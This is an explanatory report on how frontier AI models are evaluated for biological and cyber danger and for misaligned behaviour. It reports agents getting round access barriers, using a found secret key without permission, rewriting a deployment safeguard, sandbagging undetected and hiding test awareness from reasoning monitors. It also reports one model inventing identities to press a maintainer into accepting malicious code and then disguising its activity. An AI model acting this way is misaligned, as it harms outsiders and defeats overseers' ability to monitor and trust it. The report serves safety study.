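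A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The company thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so all four of its tests at this level focus on that skill. For one of them, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. The model has to identify and fix each mistake. OpenAI gave the test to 12 independent experts and set the pass mark at their 80th percentile, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct.

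The test has 156 questions, so chance could move a score like Astra's by about eight percentage points either way. Even the lower figure would be above the mark. The mark is less certain because it is the 80th percentile of a group of 12 people, and two or three of them largely determine it. A different 12 might have produced a noticeably different figure.

Astra also passed a virology test, scoring 55.78% against a pass mark of 31%, and it passed the 60-question test after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. It failed the fourth test, on mistakes in published laboratory procedures, scoring 45.37% after the adjustment against a pass mark of 54%. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. A company that required a model to pass all four tests before treating it as High would not have done so, which shows that the rule for combining tests can matter as much as the pass marks.

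### Ruling out the Critical level in biology

At OpenAI's Critical level, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. To test for this level, OpenAI had models predict the results of laboratory experiments, but it has no expert score to use as a natural pass mark. For three of the four tests, scientific collaborators supplied unpublished results, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

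| Test | What the model predicts | Best Astra-family result | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus shell, of a kind that scientists use to deliver genes, will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Protein function | How single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its activity | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry | How readily proteins from bat coronaviruses allow entry into cells through various mammals' receptors | 0.45 | 0.75 |
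| Co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in viruses that infect bacteria, and in small loops of bacterial DNA | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 (lower is better) |

The four scores use different scales. The first is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the model ranked all the variants correctly and about 0 if its ranking was unrelated to the true one. The second is the share of the variation in the measurements that the model's predictions account for. The third is a composite, and the fourth is a penalty for giving a low probability to mutations that then occurred. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over mutations, as is usual, the model gave the real mutations about one twenty-fourth of the probability required to pass.

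The term "Astra-family" includes a new helpful-only model that OpenAI also tested. This model did slightly better than Astra on cell entry and co-evolution but worse on protein function, scoring 0.35 to Astra's 0.40. Refusals therefore probably do not explain the low scores.

On capsid packaging, Astra came fairly close to OpenAI's mark, covering about three-quarters of the distance from 0.288, the score of a simple method that uses a freely available protein model. But GPT-5.6 Sol had scored practically the same as Astra, at 0.529. The two models were also nearly level on cell entry, although Astra improved on protein function, from 0.30 to 0.40. The lack of progress on two of the tests is more reassuring than the distance from the marks, because OpenAI chose where to set the marks.

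OpenAI set three of the marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for co-evolution it also used a baseline calculated from earlier mutations. It based the capsid mark on guidance from internal and external experts. OpenAI calls all of the marks preliminary, says they are difficult to set for the three newer tests, and expects to change both the methods and the marks. These marks are informed opinions about how much predictive skill would be worrying, whereas the TroubleshootingBench mark is based on the measured performance of some experts.

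The tests are also deliberately several steps away from a weapon. The viruses in the co-evolution test infect bacteria, and those in the cell-entry experiment could not reproduce. OpenAI argues that its protein test is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to manage the harder task. This is reasonable if the test measures a skill that the harder task needs. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may pick the wrong obstacle, and that a model that fails the test might still help in ways nobody measured. All four tests concern novel design, which is one of five obstacles at the Critical level that 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped identify at a workshop with OpenAI. The others are creative ideas, laboratory work, operational help and laboratory automation.

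Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate designable proteins within the task's time and computing limits. A helpful-only version of Astra also reproduced published biological AI models to 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that OpenAI's four scores give an incomplete picture of how fast design skills are improving, but they do not contradict its conclusion that Astra is below Critical.

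### Reaching the Critical verdict in cybersecurity

OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability on four public benchmarks and two of its own. Its experts then set the model to work on real software, and Irregular ran separate tests. The SRE-Bench figures below are for a single attempt.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (public) | Attack 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 100% | 78.5% |
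| ExploitGym (public) | Turn known flaws in a wide range of software into working attacks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (public) | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench (public) | Work out what programs do without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Newer ExploitBench (OpenAI) | Attack flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break into software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |
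| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 38% | 15% |

OpenAI had reason to suspect that contamination had inflated the 100% score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been given, but received full credit for an attack using a different, already public flaw that it recalled. The newer set contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

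Contamination probably explains part of the fall from 100% to 39.0%, but nobody can work out how much from the two scores. The public test gives partial credit and combines the results of five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as how often a model managed to run code of its choice. The newer flaws may also be harder. Comparing models on the same test is more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol's score was more than three-quarters of Astra's on the public test but only one-seventh of Astra's on the newer one, so anyone relying on the public test would have badly underestimated the improvement.

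Even the newer benchmark starts from known flaws, while the Critical threshold concerns a model that finds unknown ones by itself. OpenAI's experts therefore gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. In most such work, a human researcher steers the AI towards promising leads and away from dead ends. In this test, OpenAI let the experts supervise for safety and check results, but not offer ideas or influence the direction of the research.

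Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version. This took another 12 hours. An automated check might well have recorded the first attempt as a complete success. In a separate test, Astra gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

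Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, including some that involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ partly because the testers elicited Astra's capabilities differently. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed web access and a large team of agents.

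One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, but the expert tests OpenAI describes covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge how far to generalise from those tests, and it cautiously rated the model Critical. The successes its experts saw are hard to dismiss, while the failures in Irregular's tests could have several explanations.

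### How automated tests go wrong

The most common problem is saturation, when models score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI retired its two benchmarks for the High level of hacking for this reason, and it is considering retiring two of the biology tests that Astra passed. One is TroubleshootingBench, on which Astra scored 48.44% before the adjustment for refusals. Scores can level off well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or faulty. For example, OpenAI found that one of its older tests of AI research contained problems that could not be solved under the test's conditions.

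Pass marks can also stop being useful before a test saturates. Reflection AI tested 13 openly available models, including its own model Beam, on general molecular biology. SecureBio had reported that a score of 33% on this test beats the median expert. Beam came eighth with 48.5%, and the weakest model scored 43.2%. All 13 models beat the median expert, so a developer learns little from passing that mark.

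Tests sometimes reveal part of the answer. In a biology test that OpenAI has now retired, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the models that exactly one would, but some unfinished versions of the model inferred it from the name of an environment variable (a setting on the computer running the test), which included the phrase "single_true". With that information, a model could expect to score 20% by guessing, and the pass mark was 30%. OpenAI discovered the leak by reading transcripts. The final scores would not have revealed it, because Astra got 0%.

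Scoring programs make mistakes. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring software treat clear answers as missing. The company corrected for this to avoid underestimating the models. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro could not accurately tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added an AI agent to investigate each case. This probably improves the grading, but the score now depends on how reliable the agent is.

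Developers increasingly need AI graders because many of the newer questions require written answers. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI graders judge whether answers are faithful to the documents supplied with them. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o graded 100 examples from each of 12 datasets, and its verdicts were compared with reference labels. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.040 on one dataset to 0.618 on another, even though the settings were the same. A cheaper model was barely better than chance overall, yet it always produced well-formed verdicts with plausible explanations, so reading its output would not have revealed the problem.

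The figures can't be applied directly to a system card, because these datasets have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, newer graders are probably better, and the reference labels came from AI models that other researchers had calibrated against human judgements. The advice to check a grader against human judgement on each new kind of test still applies. Reflection AI, for instance, used a jury of three AI models to grade free-form biology answers. All three were also among the models it was comparing, which is a further reason to check.

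Small tests add another source of error. Zeloni and colleagues simulated a simple release rule that approves a new version if its observed pass rate is no more than three percentage points below the old one's. They made the new version five points worse and varied the test size from 20 to 200 questions. The rule approved the worse version in 29% to 42% of runs. A more careful statistical rule cut this to 22% to 35%, but it also held back a quarter to a half of the versions that had not changed. Many of the biology tests in OpenAI's system card have between 60 and about 300 questions, so a difference of a few points between two models may be mostly noise.

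### Expert red teaming and trials with people

Expert red teamers can find dangerous help that a benchmark would miss, and they can tell whether an impressive answer would be useful in practice. In one SecureBio test, models try to get around the screening of DNA orders. An Astra helpful-only model produced the first answer to receive full marks on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts reviewed that answer, found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability, and left open whether it would work in practice.

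Red teaming can show whether a model ever gives dangerous help, but it is less useful for measuring how much difference the model makes to typical users. To measure that, researchers run controlled trials with and without the model. These are often called uplift studies, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping the term and stating which AI system the trial covers, what outcome it measures, who takes part and what the comparison group has. The advice is useful because biology trials have reached very different results, largely from measuring different outcomes.

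*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 people wrote attack plans on paper for fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 139 biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Of these, 45 had only a search engine. Another 45 started with only a search engine, then revised their plans with an unreleased AI model on a second day. The remaining 49 used the model from the start.

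At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans people wrote with the model from the start and in plans they revised with it.

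The model produced no material uplift in biology, but it did in the radiological part of the study. In response, Amazon trained the model further and strengthened its content filters. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The biology trial's finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out some uplift, and a trial with groups of about 45 people and such strict conditions could miss a modest benefit. The researchers also point out that nobody carried out the plans, which is unavoidable in a study of weapons. The experts could therefore only estimate whether the plans would work, and the trial measured planning rather than laboratory skill.

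The research group Active Site tested laboratory skill directly in the summer of 2025. According to its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the five tasks as a model of the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

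In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group without it. The trial's abstract gives a P value of 0.759, meaning that if the models had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about three-quarters of the time. With so few successes in either group, the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect. Active Site also reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 counts, which suggests that the models helped somewhat with parts of the work.

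The effect was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. A benchmark score may therefore overstate how much a model helps an unskilled user, at least until the user learns to leave more of the work to it.

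Taken together, the trials suggest that the models of 2025 and early 2026 helped novices a great deal with on-screen biology problems, but much less, if at all, with planning an attack or doing laboratory work. Earlier trials had also found little benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over using the internet alone. None of these results shows how much Astra could help a novice in a laboratory.

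### When benchmarks and trials disagree

For some time, AI models have done much better on benchmarks than at helping people in the laboratory. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A few months later, novices with models of that generation did no better in Active Site's laboratory than novices without them.

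OpenAI resolves the conflict cautiously, treating Astra as High in biology because of its benchmark results. It says further laboratory trials "may ultimately change this conclusion", but it is keeping its safeguards in place until then. The drawback is that some legitimate biologists will have their requests refused because of a danger that no trial has confirmed.

Amazon's researchers require more evidence of harm. They count a model as exceeding the overall threshold only if it meets every criterion, including material uplift in the controlled trial. Experts rated 19% of the biology output as equal to expert instruction or better, nearly twice the mark of 10%, but the model did not exceed the overall threshold because the trial had found no material uplift. Gupta and colleagues soften this rule in their conclusion, where they recommend further safeguards and retesting before wide release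 if a model exceeds even one of the secondary marks, a condition that the biology result would also have met.

A benchmark result and a trial that contradicts it often concern different models, because a trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, and the developer may have released a better model by then. Active Site ran its trial from June to August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, when the models tested were at least half a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that long studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and proposes a separate series of trials, ideally every six months, to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests using periodic trials to assess the general state of the technology.

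Trials can also overestimate the danger by giving participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone, or underestimate it if the participants are few, unmotivated or unused to working with AI. Finding no effect with an older model is therefore a weak reason to remove safeguards from a newer one, though a large effect would be a strong reason to add them. GovAI advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to decide in advance which results would trigger their use.

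## Tests of how the model behaves, and simulated deployment

Developers also test how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful, because models now often work as agents that run commands, send messages and change files with little supervision. Even with an honest user, an agent may use a password nobody gave it, delete someone else's files, or claim to have checked work that it never checked.

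Capability scores are a poor guide to such behaviour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, with no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried. UK AISI thinks the details of a model's training have a large influence. Developers therefore have to measure behaviour separately from capability. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the methods for doing this as still at an early stage. A single instance in testing shows that a model can misbehave, but a release decision also depends on how often it would do so in real use.

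Results from behaviour tests now affect releases directly. OpenAI requires these tests before its staff may use a new model, and it later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The company had already tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, a breach of that AI platform involving earlier OpenAI models that were attempting difficult hacking exercises.

### Tests of whether Astra respects limits

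OpenAI built new behaviour tests before launching GPT-6 Astra and ran them on GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. The percentages below are failure rates. In the first three tests, the models ran at their maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked commands | Retrying or evading a command that a second AI model has blocked as unsafe | 5% | 0% |
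| Warnings | Getting round a barrier such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
| Planted shortcut | Attacking the surrounding test systems during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following posted instructions to act improperly, such as disclosing private information | 52% | 0% |
| Office work, without a confirmation policy | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
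| Office work, with a confirmation policy | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Each run of the warnings test begins just after the model has hit a barrier during an office job. The model should respect the barrier, even if that means leaving the job unfinished. Astra got around it in nearly one in five runs, which is still a lot. However, most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without other controls that would plausibly stop many of these attempts in practice.

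For the planted-shortcut test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, where a model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. As a shortcut, OpenAI put a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching this flag took real effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs and never attacked the shortcut. The exact figures vary slightly with the version of the test. In an updated version run later in September, Sol attacked the shortcut in 59.6% of runs and Astra again never did.

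OpenAI built the warnings and blocked-commands tests after it had finished training Astra. If a test exists during training, developers may keep adjusting the training until the scores improve, even if they never train the model on the test's questions. That improvement may not extend to situations outside the test. A test built after training avoids this problem, although it may still resemble tasks the model saw in training.

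The planted-shortcut result is harder to interpret. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, so it knew what kind of failure it most wanted to prevent. It says it built no training exercises to target the test or reproduce the incident, but its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra's score could reflect a general tendency to stay within limits, or behaviour it learned only for hacking exercises. The 19% failure rate on warnings suggests that what it learned did not generalise fully.

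In the office tests, the models worked in messaging, email, sales and project-management software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but always left a safe way to finish the job. The confirmation policy is a written instruction about when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. OpenAI supplies it by default, so the second office row, which includes it, is closer to what users would experience. In that row, Astra's failure rate is a bit more than a third of Sol's, a much smaller improvement over Sol than in the row without the policy. Adding the policy cut Sol's failures by more than half. It reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but Astra's data leaks barely changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%.

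OpenAI also tested honesty, since a model that misreports its work makes its other failures harder to find. After coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios help compare the two models, but they don't show how often either one misleads ordinary users.

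### Replaying real work

All these tests depend on their designers anticipating how a model might go wrong. Deployment simulation depends less on this, because the developer replays past real tasks with the new model and looks for any kind of problem. OpenAI did this for Astra in four steps.

1. It collected 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Each task involved at least one tool, and OpenAI could still recover the conversation and the files.
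2. It kept each conversation up to the agent's last turn, then had Sol and Astra each produce a new last turn with the software and instructions that Codex normally uses.
3. Another AI model supplied the responses of the tools. It could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to make those responses more accurate.
4. An automated monitor labelled each new turn with a type of misalignment, if it found any, and a severity from 0 to 4.

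Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at severity 4. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and, without asking, used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, a safeguard allowed only the main version of some code to go live, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. In both cases, Astra was trying to complete its task, and nobody wanted anything harmful.

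Milder flags, at severity 1 or 2, also fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. But Astra looked for credentials more often than Sol did.

The simulation can't show what Astra would have done with the task from the start, because other models wrote the earlier part of each conversation. It also covers only one turn, so it misses harm that builds up over several. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use because employees' coding work differs from what the public does with a model.

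Testers sometimes use a fixed history on purpose. In one test, UK AISI checks whether a model will continue sabotage that is already under way, a situation that a replay of ordinary office tasks would rarely produce. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 3%, and Opus 4.7 never did.

### What the counts can establish

A rate of 34 flags in 54,218 tasks is 0.063%, or about 630 per million. If a company's staff ran 100,000 such tasks a day, they would get about 63 serious flags a day. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 34 flags. If the flags were independent, a standard 95% interval would run from about 430 to 880 per million.

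The comparison with Sol is more certain. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, and by the same reasoning the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the true reduction could be well under half.

A test can find no severity-4 flags even when the true rate is above zero. If the true rate is *p* per task, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so with 54,218 tasks the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 ÷ 54,218, or about 55 per million. To lower that limit to one per million, OpenAI would need about three million tasks without a severity-4 flag.

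This calculation assumes that the labels are right and that future tasks resemble past ones. If the monitor detected only half of the severity-4 cases, the limit would double to about 110 per million. There is little evidence about what share it would detect, because the severity-4 label has appeared only in false alarms and in artificial cases that OpenAI made to check the monitor.

The labels could also favour Astra. OpenAI judged misalignment from each model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working, and found that Astra's is often shorter than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. To explain the whole drop from 73 flags to 34, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious violations less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for blatant acts, since OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions can be recognised as misaligned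 without the chain of thought. A smaller bias could still explain part of the improvement.

### When the model suspects a test

Even with perfect labels, evaluation awareness could distort the results. A model that classifies its situation as a likely test may behave better than usual, or more recklessly if it concludes that the setting is fake and its actions can't hurt anyone.

During the deployment simulation, OpenAI looked for signs in the models' reasoning that they were aware of being tested. It found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's trajectories (the records of what a model thought and did in a task) and 2.8% of Sol's. In the original work, which came from a mix of models, the rate was 0.76%. The higher rates suggest that something about the simulation revealed that it was a test, or that the newer models are more likely to suspect a test in any setting.

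To correct for this, OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had shown signs of awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. A rough calculation also suggests that the visible awareness was too rare to explain the result. Suppose all 34 of Astra's flags came from trajectories without signs of awareness, and that it would have misbehaved just as often in the other 9.6% if it had been unaware. That would add about four flags, while the gap between the models is 39. Awareness could explain more of the gap only if it were concentrated in the tasks where Astra was most likely to misbehave.

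The correction is partial because it removes only the awareness that a model writes down. Astra may notice a test without mentioning it, and it has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. In one set of experiments, OpenAI told models to follow an arbitrary rule while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI can't rule out that Astra hides its suspicions by reading its reasoning, though these results don't show that it does. Another reason for caution is that Astra sandbagged undetected when instructed to, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among the main safety findings.

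OpenAI puts more weight on a direct check of realism. It showed Sol pairs of trajectories, one real and one with Astra's simulated ending, and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing but not perfect. However, Sol is an older model, and Astra may spot flaws that Sol misses.

Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem in purpose-built tests. OpenAI found much more reasoning about graders and monitoring in the planted-shortcut test than in the simulation, although most of it was about whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI suggests treating tests that prompt such reasoning much like contaminated ones. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting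 and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of those rates and the short time it had for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

A test can also go wrong in the opposite direction, when a model treats real people as part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times across seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, of which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

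In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

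The conditions were unusual. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the permitted limits. The faulty prompt only partly explains the behavior, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

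One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was fictional, since it referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at UK AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, made as many as 16 edits suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue.

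Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. But when the researchers stopped and asked it about the situation, about four edits were enough for it to say more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed the same mismatch to a lesser extent. A developer that tests behaviour by asking a model what is right could therefore conclude that the model behaves much better than it does.

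An explicit prohibition worked better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, although with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. OpenAI reports that UK AISI saw a similar effect when it tested Astra before release. In simulated challenges, Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Clear limits evidently help, but a developer can't rely on them alone.

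Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task influenced its conclusions about the facts. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would be unlikely if the mistakes were random.

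This is a problem for monitors that read a model's reasoning, including the kind OpenAI used to label its deployment simulation. If a model's reasoning leads it to treat an attack as harmless, that reasoning may look innocent. Anthropic found that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident.

The researchers also built 100 new simulated hacking challenges to test whether the incident was a fluke. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Astra did worse than Sol, the reverse of the result in OpenAI's planted-shortcut test. Astra may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, since it stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. It was still exceeding the limits of its task, and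 Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same assumption in July. The researchers advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model states that it is in a simulation.

Newer Anthropic models did far better, with Mythos 5.1 trying to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 had mentioned in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. UK AISI's researchers say they can't confidently credit training. A developer that saw the same drop in malicious attempts in a pre-release test would face the same uncertainty.

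These results don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The experiments all involved hacking challenges with the usual filters off, and UK AISI had seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The incident is more informative about agents working inside a developer or a testing laboratory, where such conditions are common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Those models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

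Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both problems in earlier system cards, so its testing had already found them. The harder job was to work out what they could lead to once a model had a difficult task and a live internet connection.

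## Testing by outside evaluators before release

AI companies designed and ran most of the tests described so far, and a bad result can stop a launch. They therefore let outsiders test some models before release. Outsiders may know more than the company about a particular danger, and they have less to gain from a good result. But they can only work with the models, information and time that the company gives them.

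Two of the main evaluators are government bodies, UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI. The others are private. METR studies how much models can do on their own and how well companies monitor them. Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage, SecureBio for biological dangers, and Irregular for hacking ability.

No evaluator tests every model. The main text of Astra's system card covers tests by UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, but none by METR or CAISI. METR had evaluated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release and published a summary in June 2026.

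### What evaluators receive

An evaluator measuring capability needs a model with as few safeguards as possible, while one testing the safeguards needs the version that customers will use. An evaluator studying behaviour also benefits from seeing the model's written reasoning, because an honest mistake and deliberate sabotage can look the same from outside. For Astra, OpenAI disclosed these arrangements:

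| Evaluator | Subject | Version and safeguards | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | A pre-release model and a helpful-only model, with classifiers off; two more versions with safeguards | Time not disclosed |
| UK AISI | Behaviour, and how easily people can monitor the model | Not disclosed | Access to raw reasoning; "limited" time |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning |
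| Irregular | Hacking | Not disclosed | No public internet access; time not disclosed |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | Jailbreaks | The model with its safeguards | Feedback on which safeguard had blocked a request; time not disclosed |

The jailbreak tests suggest that access can affect what testers find. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write attacks, and then added protections against them. Its internal testers could often read Astra's reasoning and the confidential rules that its safeguards enforce. They also had a lot of computing power, so access may not explain the whole difference.

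Gaps in access can also limit which models evaluators can compare. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

### How long they have

Most of the testing periods that companies have disclosed are short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects examples up to April 2026. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some entries by hand. The table gives some of these examples and adds Apollo's test of Astra.

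| Model | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
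| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |

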